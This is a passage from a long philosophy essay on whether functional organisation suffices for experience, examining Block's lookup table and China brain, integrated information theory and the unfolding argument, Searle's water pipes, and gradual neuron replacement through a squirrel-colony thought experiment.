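Block concludes that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that whatever intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. If the machine produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well he plays. But Block thinks a machine would have intelligence of its own if engineers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems.

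Block also uses the machine against a common defence of functionalism. Some functionalists say that if you found little people running your best friend's head, you should still believe he has a mind, because internal differences that never affect behaviour don't matter. If the machine has no mind, this defence fails. Anyone who thinks the squirrel colony feels pain then needs a reason beyond its behaviour.

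Block's argument is about thought and reason. Extending it to experience takes a further step, because an animal may feel pain even if it cannot hold a conversation. The step is still tempting, because nothing happens in the card room except squirrels fetching cards, and they fetch a card about agony the same way they fetch one about breakfast.

### Two ways to defend claim A against the table

Nobody could make the table. Suppose the judge has only a thousand possible things to say at each turn. The team needs a thousand replies for the first turn, a million for the second and 10⁸¹ for the twenty-seventh, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A table for the whole body would be far larger. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Even if each fibre can only fire or not fire, one nerve can deliver 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰) patterns at a single moment, and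 the table needs a separate card for every sequence of these patterns.

This matters if claim A is only meant to hold under the laws of nature, as Pelczar's input-output functionalism is. If the table is impossible under those laws, it isn't a counterexample. A smaller table could exist, but only for a simpler creature. If a creature's only input is a lamp that is on or off, 2,046 cards cover every history up to ten moments long. But few people are confident that such a simple creature feels anything, so we learn little about A by replacing its insides with cards. The table is a better objection to the view that having a mind simply means having the right dispositions, because that view should hold for imaginary systems too.

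Pain might occur while people prepare the table. To fill in the cards for your brain, they have to work out how it would respond to each history, perhaps by running a squirrel colony through them all. But a defender of A can't rely on this pain, because A requires the pain to occur in the system that behaves as you do now.

We can also remove the makers by supposing that the right words got onto the cards by luck. The table would then produce the same behaviour, but that behaviour wouldn't come from anyone's intelligence. Block would have to rely on another of his claims, that the table's processing lacks the richness intelligence requires. He admits he can't say much about what this richness is.

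### Integrated information theory

The one-way chain copies far more of what happens in a brain than the table does. But integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that the chain would feel nothing.

IIT starts from features that its supporters find in every experience, such as being specific and unified, and is used to work out what a physical system must be like to have them. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, explain that a conscious system must exist for itself, which physically means having causal power over itself as a whole. The structure of this power, called the cause-effect structure, is supposed to account for every aspect of the experience. Another rule, exclusion, allows each component to take part in only one experience at a time.

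Φ (phi) measures how far a system acts on itself as a whole rather than as separate parts. A system's current state limits what its previous state could have been and what its next state can be. To find Φ, we divide the system in two, block the influence of one part on the other, and see how much this weakens those limits. We do this for each possible division, and Φ is roughly the amount of weakening from the division that makes the least difference.

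Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, give a general form for such measures, Φ = D(M*p* ‖ M̂*p*). Here M is the table of the system's transition probabilities, M̂ is that table after the division, *p* is a distribution over starting states, and D is a distance between the two resulting distributions.

A heap of sand has a Φ of about zero, because its grains do nothing together that they wouldn't do separately. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a comparison between two networks of six on-off units. One is mostly feed-forward, meaning that signals run from input to output without returning, and has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, the theory's unit. The other has many loops and a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

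### Unfolding a pair of squirrels

Imagine a lamp and two squirrels, P and Q, each with a flag. P raises its flag if, a moment earlier, the lamp was on or Q's flag was up. Q copies the position P's flag was in a moment earlier. A lever moves whenever Q's flag is up. Both flags start down, and the lamp flashes once.

| Moment | Lamp | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | down | down |
| 1 | off | up | down |
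| 2 | off | down | up |
| 3 | off | up | down |
| 4 | off | down | up |

The lever moves at moments 2, 4, 6 and so on for ever, so the pair works as a simple memory of the flash. While the lamp is off, each squirrel's next move depends entirely on the other. If P can't see Q, nothing in the pair determines what P will do next, and the same is true of Q if it can't see P. Blocking either influence removes information about what the pair will do next, so Φ is greater than zero.

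Twelve squirrels, P₁ to P₆ and Q₁ to Q₆, can produce the same lever movements for six moments, with each squirrel acting once. P₁ raises its flag at moment 1 if the lamp was on at moment 0. Q₂ copies P₁ at moment 2. P₃ raises its flag at moment 3 if Q₂'s flag was up or the lamp was on at moment 2, and the rest follow the same pattern. The lever obeys Q₁ at moment 1, Q₂ at moment 2, and so on. It moves exactly as before for all 64 possible sequences of lamp signals in that time.

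But no squirrel in the chain affects any squirrel that acted before it. If we divide the chain between moments 3 and 4 and block all influence from the later squirrels on the earlier ones, nothing changes, so Φ is zero. The chain matches the original pair only until the squirrels run out, so a chain can copy a looped system only for a finite time.

Unlike the card table, the chain grows only in proportion to the time it covers. If a brain takes a thousand steps a second, an hour of its activity needs 3.6 million squirrels for each neuron, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ in all. That is an absurd number, roughly two thousand for every square metre of land on Earth, but it is far smaller than 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰.

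### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use this possibility in *The Unfolding Argument* against what they call causal structure theories. According to these theories, a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. IIT is one example, and recurrent processing theory is another. According to recurrent processing theory, we become conscious of what we see when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. The argument has four premises.

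1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any looped system, there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can tell them apart by physical measurement, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what we are trying to discover.

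They therefore argue that causal structure theories are false if their supporters accept that the chain is conscious, and outside science if the supporters deny it, because no experiment could then support the theories.

The second premise rests on theorems showing that both looped and feed-forward networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like with a finite number of neurons. Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the original tissue did, so the patient still describes the drizzle of the rain as music to her ears. An IIT supporter may have to say that her experience of sound has changed or disappeared, though nothing she says or does would show it.

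We can also raise the Φ of a feed-forward system without changing its output. Suppose a feed-forward network computes a function F in two stages, *f* and then *h*. Between them we insert a densely looped device that applies a scrambling function *g*, followed by a feed-forward network that applies *g*⁻¹ to undo this. The output is still F, but the whole system now has the Φ of the device, which can be as high as we like. A crowd of squirrels could scramble the signals from the eyes, and a second crowd could unscramble them before they reached the mouth. Doerig and colleagues say that, with the right device, one could build a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

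They do accept that Φ might be useful in practice. A measurable proxy for Φ is low in coma and high in wakefulness. They explain this by efficiency, since looped networks usually need fewer neurons than feed-forward ones and a brain has to fit inside a skull. Φ could therefore rise and fall with consciousness in humans without being identical to it.

The fourth premise seems too strong if we read it strictly. If we may never use internal measurements as evidence, then no theory that mentions anything inside the head can pass a test, whether or not it mentions loops. Doerig and colleagues think that global workspace theory escapes the argument. On that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, and a feed-forward network can broadcast too. But they concede that the argument applies to the theory if it requires loops as such. The same goes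 for causal-role functionalism. If the argument succeeds, it threatens anyone who rejects claim A because of how a system works inside.

Even then, it doesn't show that the chain feels anything. The chain would describe the look of red exactly as you do, but IIT supporters and their critics both predict that, so its reports don't help decide whether it is conscious.

### Same transitions, different Φ

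A chain usually needs more parts than the loop it replaces, so Φ might be measuring how efficiently a system does its job. Hanson and Walker rule this out with pairs of systems that have the same number of states. When squirrels act out one of the looped systems, two squirrels each watch both flags. The first raises its flag if both flags were up, and the second raises its flag if at least one was. In the one-way version, the first squirrel ignores the second and leaves its own flag as it is, while the second follows the same rule as before.

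| Looped pair | One-way pair |
|---|---|
| 00 stays at 00 | 00 stays at 00 |
| 11 stays at 11 | 01 stays at 01 |
| 10 goes to 01 | 10 goes to 11 |
| 01 stays at 01 | 11 stays at 11 |

Each row on the left has a counterpart on the right. Both pairs have two states that they never leave and can't reach from any other state, and a third that leads to a fourth, where they stay. Hanson and Walker call such systems isomorphic. To get the same behaviour from both, we have to connect the lever differently. If it moves when both flags are up in the looped pair, it must move when only the second flag is up in the one-way pair. Yet Φ is above zero in every state of the looped pair and zero in the one-way pair.

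Their other example begins with three units connected in loops, again with Φ above zero wherever it can be calculated. In the one-way version, one squirrel flips its flag at every moment, another never moves its flag, and a third copies the one that never moves. The states of this group still follow one another in the same pattern as those of the original three units.

Hanson and Walker argue that the two systems in each pair differ only in the labels on their states, and that any measure of consciousness should give isomorphic systems the same value. But "label" is the wrong word for the position of a squirrel's flag. Whether the first squirrel watches the second is a physical fact, and blocking its view changes what happens in one pair of squirrels but not in the other. Their proposal also treats each state of a system as having no parts. As the last section explained, a rock with a clock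 and a dial can match any pattern of such states if we group its own states suitably, so a defender of the proposal needs some other way to avoid giving the rock the same value as the system it matches.

The result is also less general than the unfolding argument. Hanson and Walker point out that some computations have no one-way version of the same size, because they need everything a looped system of that size can do. A one-way version still exists in those cases, but it has more states.

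Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, accepts such examples but draws the opposite conclusion. IIT supporters have long used toy models, usually networks of three to six on-off units, because the full calculation is impossible for much larger systems. These models show that two systems can have the same outputs, or even the same whole-system transitions, while their components interact very differently. According to IIT, the quality of an experience depends on what every subset of the components does, so whole-system transitions alone don't determine it. Albantakis holds that the examples clarify what IIT implies, and that whether the theory is true has to be decided on other grounds.

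### Testing a theory by what people report

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the unfolding argument into the substitution argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). In Albantakis's summary, if we could replace the mechanisms of a conscious system so that it became unconscious but responded exactly as before, then those mechanisms can't be necessary to explain our data about consciousness. The argument doesn't depend on loops, since the replacement could be a chain, a card table or anything else that changes what a theory predicts about experience while leaving the reports unchanged. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) argues similarly that, in IIT, the process that supposedly generates consciousness needn't accompany any particular behaviour, so nobody can test the theory's predictions directly.

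A theory can avoid the substitution argument by linking experience to reports so strictly that the two always match, but then no report could count against it. For example, a behaviourist theory that defines pain as the disposition to complain of pain avoids the argument, but no experiment could test it.

Albantakis and Tononi reply that experience depends on what a system is rather than what it does. We can fix our eyes on a single dot on a blank screen, and a camera with a simple control system can point at it too. But we also see an expanse of places around the dot, near and far, large and small. The camera's ability to find the dot gives us no reason to think that it has an experience like this. To find out whether it does, they argue, we should look for something inside the system that could account for the expanse.

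IIT supporters think a theory of consciousness should first explain the experiences of healthy adults, who know what they are experiencing. One of Albantakis's examples is the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute nothing to experience. IIT supporters attribute this to its separate modules and mostly feed-forward wiring. Another example is the loss of consciousness in deep sleep, which they relate to a breakdown in how cortical neurons affect one another. If the theory succeeds in many such cases, they think we can trust it when we apply it to systems whose reports we don't know how to interpret. They give the chain's reports no weight, because there may be no experience to check those reports against.

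Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that this undermines IIT. If experience can change as completely as IIT implies while reports stay the same, experience has no effect on what anyone says. We then can't trust reports of first-person experience, but IIT's axioms rest on those reports. They conclude that anyone who accepts IIT has to reject its axioms.

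An IIT supporter can say that she knows her own experience directly and doesn't need to hear herself describe it. This helps in her own case, but a science needs people to compare their reports. The system that smells ham and says "cat" might know what it is smelling, but its published report would still describe a cat. To trust published reports, we have to assume that in human brains the structure behind an experience is reliably linked to the structure behind the report. This may well be true, for reasons of efficiency and evolution, but IIT doesn't guarantee it.

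### One squirrel and a ledger

The ledger has a row for each neuron and two columns, "now" and "next". A single squirrel goes down the page. For each row, it looks up the neuron's inputs in the "now" column, applies the neuron's rule and writes the result under "next". When it reaches the end, it pulls the levers, checks the lamps, copies "next" into "now" and starts again.

It needs both columns because the neurons in a brain work in parallel. The three-squirrel colony from the last section, in which Z copies X, goes from 100 to 001. A squirrel that overwrote the old entries would change X to 0 first, then copy that 0 into Z's row and end up with 000.

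At one row a second, a single pass through 86 billion rows takes about 2,700 years. But if we slow the body and its surroundings to match, the behaviour is the same as yours. Unlike the card table, the ledger also goes through every step between the burn and the cry. If a neuron would have fired halfway through, its row records the firing at the corresponding point. If a child changes an entry, later entries change just as the neurons' later activity would have.

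The ledger and the colony therefore follow the same algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that different things can carry out. They differ in their physical causal structure, which is how their material parts affect one another. In the colony, Y sees X's flag, but in the ledger, X's ink mark has no direct effect on Y's. Every influence between rows passes through the same squirrel, so all 86 billion rows stop changing if it falls asleep.

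Albantakis and Tononi think this sort of difference determines whether ordinary computers are conscious, since these also use a few shared parts to update a large store of states. Whatever program it ran, a computer would probably break up into many small causal entities rather than form a single one. So the computer as a whole wouldn't be conscious, even if it simulated your neurons in extraordinary detail. But they think a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. By their reasoning, the dedicated colony might feel something like what you feel, but the ledger would not.

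Chandaria and colleagues describe an example from Findlay and others in which a looped network of four units has a Φ of 391.25 ibits, while a 117-unit computer that reproduces its outputs has a Φ of less than 6 ibits. Two systems can therefore behave the same way and differ greatly in Φ. The example is evidence against claim A, but it doesn't isolate what is special about the ledger because, as Chandaria and colleagues note, the network and the computer use different algorithms.

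### Why computational functionalists and IIT disagree

Chandaria and colleagues rank descriptions of a system on five levels, from coarse to fine: its behaviour, its computation, its intrinsic causal structure, how it works as an organism, and how it interacts with its environment. On their account, two systems with the same intrinsic causal structure also have the same computation and behaviour, but systems with the same computation can differ in causal structure. They think much of the dispute between theories of consciousness is about which level matters.

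| Arrangement | Behaviour | Algorithm | Physical causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated colony | Same as yours | Same | Same, at the neuron grain |
| Card table | Same, up to a time limit | Different | Different |
| One-way chain | Same, up to a time limit | Same, if it copies every step | Different |
| Ledger | Same | Same | Different |

A computational functionalist thinks that experience depends on the algorithm. She can deny that the card table has any experience and still accept that the ledger has your experience, because the ledger goes through the algorithm's steps and the table skips them. For her, the squirrel with the pencil is an implementation detail. The chain is a harder case for her. Chandaria and colleagues count a deep feed-forward network that mimics a looped one as following the same algorithm, but a network trained only to give the same outputs might follow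 a different one.

IIT supporters think experience depends on which physical parts of a system affect which others. An algorithm leaves this out, so they consider it too coarse a description. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish two readings of global workspace theory that differ on whether this physical structure matters. On the first, it is enough that a system selects some information and broadcasts it. On the second, widely separated parts of the system must physically drive one another into a self-sustaining burst of shared activity. The ledger could record the whole burst, but it would not meet the second requirement because its rows don't drive one another.

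The two sides also disagree about the cases between the ledger and the colony. We could split the ledger's rows between two squirrels, then among four, and so on until each squirrel had one row and showed its entry by raising a flag. The body's behaviour and the algorithm would stay the same throughout. A computational functionalist expects the experience to stay the same too. An IIT supporter expects Φ to change somewhere along the way, though we couldn't tell where from anything the body says.

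The ledger is also a problem for claim B. Each row has its own place on the page, and its entries change as the neurons' rules require, so the ledger seems to meet Chalmers's definition of having the brain's causal structure. Anyone who accepts this but thinks the ledger feels nothing has to reject B as well as A. Shiller's requirement of causal integration would exclude the ledger, because the squirrel, not the rows, makes the changes. But a defender of B who excludes it on those grounds has to explain why an influence that passes through a shared squirrel counts for less than one that passes through the air from a flag to an eye.

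## The argument that the squirrel brain would feel nothing

The ledger is a problem for claim B only if ink marks updated by one squirrel can share a brain's causal structure. The original colony doesn't raise that doubt, because it has a separate squirrel for each neuron. Many people who imagine the colony are sure that it would not feel your burn. If they are right, claim B is false. But they are relying on intuition, with no measurement to support it, and philosophers disagree about how much evidence such intuitions provide.

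### A mill and a stadium

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagines a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor finds parts pushing one another and nothing that would explain a perception. Duncan points out in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that it isn't clear how Leibniz gets from this to the conclusion that thought has no material explanation. Some readers think Leibniz relies on our failure to find an explanation, and others think he relies on the unity of the thinking subject.

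On either reading, Leibniz's mill argument applies to a brain as much as to the colony, since a visitor to an enlarged brain would see charged atoms passing through pores. Leibniz could welcome this because he was arguing against materialism in general, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that brains feel pain and squirrel colonies don't.

In *The Game*, the Soviet physicist and science-fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov (1961) replaces the machinery with people. Professor Zarubin gathers 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium and gives them rules for passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The narrator, for example, cuts each number down to its first four digits and passes it on. The next day Zarubin reveals that they were acting as the parts of a computer and had translated a sentence into Russian from Portuguese, which none of them knows.

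Zarubin concludes that machines can't think. A delegate, Golovin, objects that nobody credits a single neuron with thoughts either, because many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin replies that, in that case, the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the participants could conceive of, and Golovin sits down.

He gave up too soon. No squirrel feels the burn in the finger, but no neuron does either, so we can't infer from the parts that the whole feels nothing. Zarubin's only remaining argument is that superthoughts over a football pitch sound ridiculous. A functionalist could even agree with Zarubin about the stadium, because it ran a translation program, which is nothing like the organisation of a whole brain.

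### Block's little men

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, first published in 1978, removes that way out by giving the crowd the organisation of a person. He accuses functionalism of "liberalism", meaning that it ascribes minds to things that don't have them. He thinks his crowds are a problem for every version of functionalism, but he sets up the case with a simple one, machine functionalism, which identifies each mental state with a state in a machine table. He illustrates such a table with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes five-cent and ten-cent coins.

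| State | A nickel goes in | A dime goes in |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Nothing comes out; go to S2 | A Coke comes out; stay in S1 |
| S2 | A Coke comes out; go to S1 | A Coke and a nickel come out; go to S1 |

The table specifies only how S1 and S2 relate to each other, to the coins and to the Cokes. Nobody thinks the machine wants a dime when it is in S1. Machine functionalists claim that a vastly larger table describes you, and that your pain is one of the states in it.

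Block then imagines a body like yours with a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs light lamps inside the head, and buttons fire the motor nerves. A card on a bulletin board shows the current state. Little men in the head each carry out one square of your table. For example, one man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and the lamp for input 17 lights up, which rarely happens.

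In the second version, the government of China agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. A billion citizens with two-way radios replace the little men, and satellites display the state card in the sky. Block considers the objection that a flood of the Yangtze would disrupt this system but not you. He replies that only nerve signals in the artificial body count as inputs, so the flood is a breakdown, like a bomb in a computer. By the same reasoning, a hawk flying over the squirrel colony is not an input to the squirrel brain.

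Later writers often retell the story with one person for each neuron, as Shiller does, but in Block's version each citizen handles one square of a table. The three squirrels from earlier have eight possible states together, so Block would need eight little men to run them, and only one would act at each step. His robot goes through the right sequence of states, but it has no separate part for each neuron. Someone who accepts claim B at the neuron grain can therefore agree with Block that the robot feels nothing.

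Assigning one man to each square also takes far more than a billion men. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that Paul and Patricia Churchland put the minimum at 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, roughly the number of on-off patterns that a hundred million cells can form. A colony with one squirrel per neuron needs only 86 billion squirrels.

### A doubt, not a proof

Block claims only that there is a prima facie doubt that the robot has any experience, meaning a doubt that stands unless something removes it. Suppose machine functionalists identify an experience, Q, with a state in the table, S. If there is nothing it is like to be the robot, the robot can be in S without having Q, so Q and S are different. Any doubt that the robot has experience is therefore also a doubt that Q is S. Block calls this the Absent Qualia Argument.

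Block gives two reasons for taking the doubt seriously. First, the robot's makers set up the little men to copy us. Pain may be the best explanation of a person's scream, but we already know that the robot screams because its makers designed it to scream as we do. Second, the robot differs from us in its psychology (how it processes information) and in its neurophysiology, and Block thinks it reasonable to suppose that our mental states depend on at least one of these.

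The squirrel brain weakens the second reason, because it processes information exactly as you do even though its neurophysiology differs from yours. Block, the philosopher best known for the intuition, considers almost the same case in a note, where a billion little men each simulate one of your neurons. He writes that intuition "seems to founder" here, because the device would be like you in its psychological mechanisms but unlike you in its neurological ones, except at a very abstract level of description.

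Block thinks there is a good reason to grant some mental states to a system with our psychology, since any true psychological theory about you would also be true of it. The colony could then remember your birthday and believe that the pan is hot. He still doubts that it would have qualia, which he suspects lie outside psychology's subject matter, because psychologists would get the same results from a subject without qualia as from one with them.

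If the colony shares your beliefs, it believes it has a headache whenever you would believe you have one. If it feels nothing, that belief is false, and it is hard to see how anyone could be wrong about having a headache. Block replies that people can be wrong about whether they are in pain. He adds that if they can't be, we should conclude that the colony lacks the belief as well as the pain, which would make things worse for functionalism.

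Mimicry is also a weaker reason to deny pain than it seems. The squirrels' training explains why the mouth says "ow", but your neurons' activity explains why yours does, and you are still in pain. Knowing that something is a copy removes one of our usual grounds for ascribing pain to it, but doesn't give us grounds for denying that it is in pain.

### Searle's water pipes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) describes a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching symbols. The man understands no Chinese, and Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Some of his critics proposed a program that simulates every firing at every synapse (the junctions between neurons) in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by imagining that the man looks up which valves to open in a huge system of water pipes, in which each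 connection corresponds to a synapse. Once he has opened the right valves, the Chinese answer comes out at the far end.

Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone suggests that the two together do, he asks us to suppose that the man memorises the system and does all the firings in his imagination. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

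The argument is about understanding, but we could ask the same question about the pain of a burn. A harder problem is that the man, not the pipes, opens the valves, so this system is more like the ledger, or the fast squirrel who moves everyone's flags, than like the colony. It would have the colony's causal structure only if the water pressure in some pipes opened the valves in others. The man would then no longer be needed, and there would be nobody left to memorise the system. If he imagined the whole system instead, he would be running a ledger in his head.

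Searle says that the pipes copy only the formal structure of the firings and leave out the brain's causal properties. But pipes that open one another's valves have causal properties, and at the level of neurons these form the same pattern as the brain's. So he must mean some further power that doesn't come with the pattern. He allows that materials other than neurons might have it, and calls this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. But nobody has tested pipes or squirrels for this power. When Searle says that the pipes lack it, he relies, as Zarubin did, on the absurdity of saying otherwise. Cuda answered him with a case in which homunculi gradually take over from the neurons.

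### Is the way it seems evidence?

Applied to the squirrels, the argument runs as follows.

1. The squirrel brain has the same functional organisation as your brain, at the grain of neurons.
2. It seems plain that the squirrel brain has no experience.
3. If something seems plain to us after careful thought, that is evidence that it is true.
4. So there is evidence that functional organisation is not enough for experience, and that claim B is false.

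Some functionalists say that this begs the question. *Function and Phenomenology* quotes David Cole, who complained in 1994 that critics simply suppose a system with the right organisation and no experience, which amounts to supposing that functionalism is false. That is a fair complaint against anyone who stipulates that the system has no experience. But in the second premise, we describe the squirrels, leave open what the colony feels, and report what we are inclined to think.

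Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Block himself warns that intuitions are fallible. People once found it obvious that the earth stands still. Most English speakers reject the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell" at first hearing, though it is grammatical and means that the horse which somebody raced past the barn fell over. In both cases, a good theory showed that the intuition was wrong. We have no agreed theory of experience that could either correct or support our intuition about the squirrels.

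**Brains also seem unsuited to experience.** Block raises an objection to his own argument, that a lump of quivering grey stuff may seem no more suitable a home for qualia than a crowd of little men. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, suggests one reason for this. He lists seeming irreducible to anything physical or functional among the possible essential features of consciousness, though this appearance may be mistaken. If that feature is essential, every mechanism will seem unable to produce consciousness, including any that can.

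Block answers that each of us knows we have a brain and qualia. This knowledge overrides the doubt about brains, and we have nothing like it for homunculi. He is right that the two cases differ. But his answer leaves the intuition with very little weight, because he concedes that a system can look empty and still have experience. Suppose, for illustration, that a mechanism without experience always looks empty when we inspect its parts, and that one with experience looks empty 95 times in 100. Someone who began at even odds and then found that the colony looked empty should lower the chance that it feels something from 50 per cent to just under 49.

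A defender of the argument could say that we react differently to the two cases. We are merely puzzled about how brains could feel, but it seems clear that the squirrels, as a group, couldn't feel your burn. If she is reporting her reaction honestly, it is unfair to use the numbers above against her. But then she has to explain why this stronger reaction depends on whether the squirrels have experience as a group, and not on the fur, flags and distance.

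**Nobody can picture 86 billion squirrels.** At one per square metre, they would cover slightly more ground than Austria. When we try, we picture a field with a few dozen squirrels, and a few dozen neurons wouldn't feel anything either. The Churchlands made a similar objection to Block, arguing that a crowd as large as his example needs is beyond comprehension. This is a good reason to distrust the second premise, but not a reason to believe the opposite, since a landslide also has billions of parts and we don't think it might have feelings we fail to imagine.

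When we look for experience in the colony, we look in the individual animals, because that is where we know how to find it. Dneprov's narrator was at the stadium and remembers heat, boredom and a pretty student, but no Portuguese. We can likewise imagine being one of the squirrels and noticing only three flags and an empty stomach. This doesn't show that the colony feels nothing, because no single squirrel would have access to the colony's experience, if it has any. The only way we can imagine being the colony is to imagine being you with a burned hand, and a critic will say that this assumes what we are trying to find out.

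**The colony is too slow.** Block considers this objection to his nation of China thought experiment, in which the nation would be too slow to notice most of what went on around it. He asks us to imagine intelligent beings who look almost inanimate to us until we watch time-lapse films that show them talking to one another. They can make sense of us only in slow motion. Block thinks it crude to treat time scale as all-important. He adds that a crowd working at normal speed is at least conceivable, and that his argument needs only a conceivable case.

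This answer works equally well against the intuition. Dneprov's narrator handles about seventy numbers in three hours, while a busy neuron might fire that many pulses in a second or two. If slowness doesn't prevent a system from having a mind, we can't tell whether the colony has one by watching a squirrel sit still for minutes at a time.

Block considers a reply his opponents might make. Suppose an X-ray showed that your head contained thousands of "tiny, trained fleas", each in charge of one square of your table. You would still have your headache, so you might say that flea brains can obviously feel. Block answers that someone who doubts that fleas can produce experience also doubts, for the same reason, that he has fleas in his head. Raising the X-ray case against him is like asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. Block's answer seems right. We should conclude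 that flea brains can feel if we found the fleas, but nobody has found any, so the X-ray story can't support claim B.

Block's argument survives mainly as a point about the burden of proof. He thinks we should reject a doctrine if we can't explain away an absurd consequence of it, have no independent reason to believe that consequence, and have no good reason to believe the doctrine itself. The replies about size, speed and point of view partly explain away the absurdity, but they don't give a reason to believe that the colony feels anything, so a functionalist still needs an argument of her own.

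### What people say about groups

Philosophers have also studied whether people outside philosophy share the intuition. In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about a company, Acme Corp., on a seven-point scale from "sounds weird" to "sounds natural". Sentences in which Acme intended to release a product or wanted to change its image sounded natural, while those in which it experienced great joy or felt pain sounded much less natural. It also sounded more natural to say that Acme was upset about a court ruling than that it was feeling upset. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily attribute thoughts and plans to groups, but not feelings.

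The last pair of sentences isn't a clean comparison, since only one of them mentions the ruling. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2009) objected more generally that companies differ from people in how they function and behave, as well as in what they are made of. A company has no hand to pull back from a hot pan, for example. Companies' low ratings for pain might therefore reflect differences that matter to a functionalist, and the squirrel brain doesn't differ from you in those ways.

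Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols (2013) argued that when people accept that a group, such as a company, thinks or feels something, they often mean that its members do. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian (2010) compared people in the United States and Hong Kong, and reported that the reluctance to ascribe experience to groups depends partly on culture.

None of this tests the second premise directly, because a rating of a sentence about Acme isn't a judgement about a working copy of a brain. An experiment with the squirrel case would measure how many people find it obvious that the colony feels nothing. If their answers varied a lot with upbringing, that would count against the third premise, since upbringing has no obvious connection with what squirrels can jointly feel. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because people might all be detecting the same fact or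 might all find it equally hard to consider the whole system instead of the individual squirrels.

### Why squirrels?

A brain made of squirrels is funny, and we can easily mistake that for evidence that it would feel nothing. Brains made of other parts affect our intuitions in other ways. If the parts are people, their own minds draw our attention away from the whole. Water pipes have no minds, but they are slow and we can see how they work. Silicon chips are small, fast and usually hidden in a case, so when we imagine a robot with a chip for each neuron, we tend to picture its face instead of the chips.

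We can vary these features one at a time without changing the pattern of cause and effect. Suppose the squirrels shrink to the size of Block's fleas, work as fast as neurons and live inside the skull of a friend of ten years, who is crying because she has burned her hand. The claim that nobody is in pain becomes much harder to accept. Now suppose we enlarge an ordinary brain to the size of Austria and slow it down two hundred times. It seems about as likely to feel a burn as the colony does. If our judgements change this much when only size, speed and visibility change, much of the original reaction was to those features.

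For a functionalist, it shouldn't matter whether a brain is made of squirrels, people, chips or pipes. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the material can say that it should matter, but our reactions don't fit her view well either. Many people find it easier to believe that a brain of chips has feelings than that a brain of squirrels does, although squirrels are made of living cells, including neurons, and chips are not. So even if biology matters, the squirrel brain seems absurd to us for some other reason.

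Some verdicts of this kind have better support. Block imagines a sheik who manipulates Bolivia's economy until its credits, debits and growth rates mirror his own mental states, and takes it as given that the economy would have no mental states. We can explain what is wrong with this case without relying on intuition. The sheik may use any economic quantity he likes, such as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments, so the match depends largely on how he labels these quantities, as it did with Putnam's rock. By contrast, the squirrels respond to one another whether or not anyone has labelled them.

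## The argument from replacing neurons one at a time

A functionalist can argue that the colony feels something by starting with a person who certainly does and imagining her turned into the colony one neuron at a time. At each step, surgeons replace a neuron with a squirrel that does its job, so nothing she says or does changes. If the finished colony feels nothing, she must have lost her experience at some point during the replacement, and it is hard to say when or how.

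Zenon Pylyshyn used an early version of the argument in a 1980 reply to Searle. He imagined chips replacing more and more of the cells in your brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. If Searle was right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn found this view astonishing. His example was about meaning, though, and he didn't discuss what would happen to your pains.

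### Fred's trillion operations

Cuda (1985) described the change in more detail in *Against Neural Chauvinism*. Homunculi replace the neurons of a man called Fred over a long series of operations. Cuda's opponents, who include Searle, have to say what happens to Fred's mind at each stage.

1. Before the first operation, Fred has an ordinary brain, and everyone agrees that he has a mind.
2. Early in the series, a few homunculi read the neurons around them and adjust those neurons as the missing ones would have done. If Fred has already lost his mind, it depended on a few cells out of billions, and ordinary people lose more than that without noticing.
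3. Fred goes about his business for a few days after an operation. Later in the series, homunculi do much of the work, but he still recognises his friends and complains of headaches. An opponent has to decide whether he has a whole mind, part of one or none, and nothing he does will help her.
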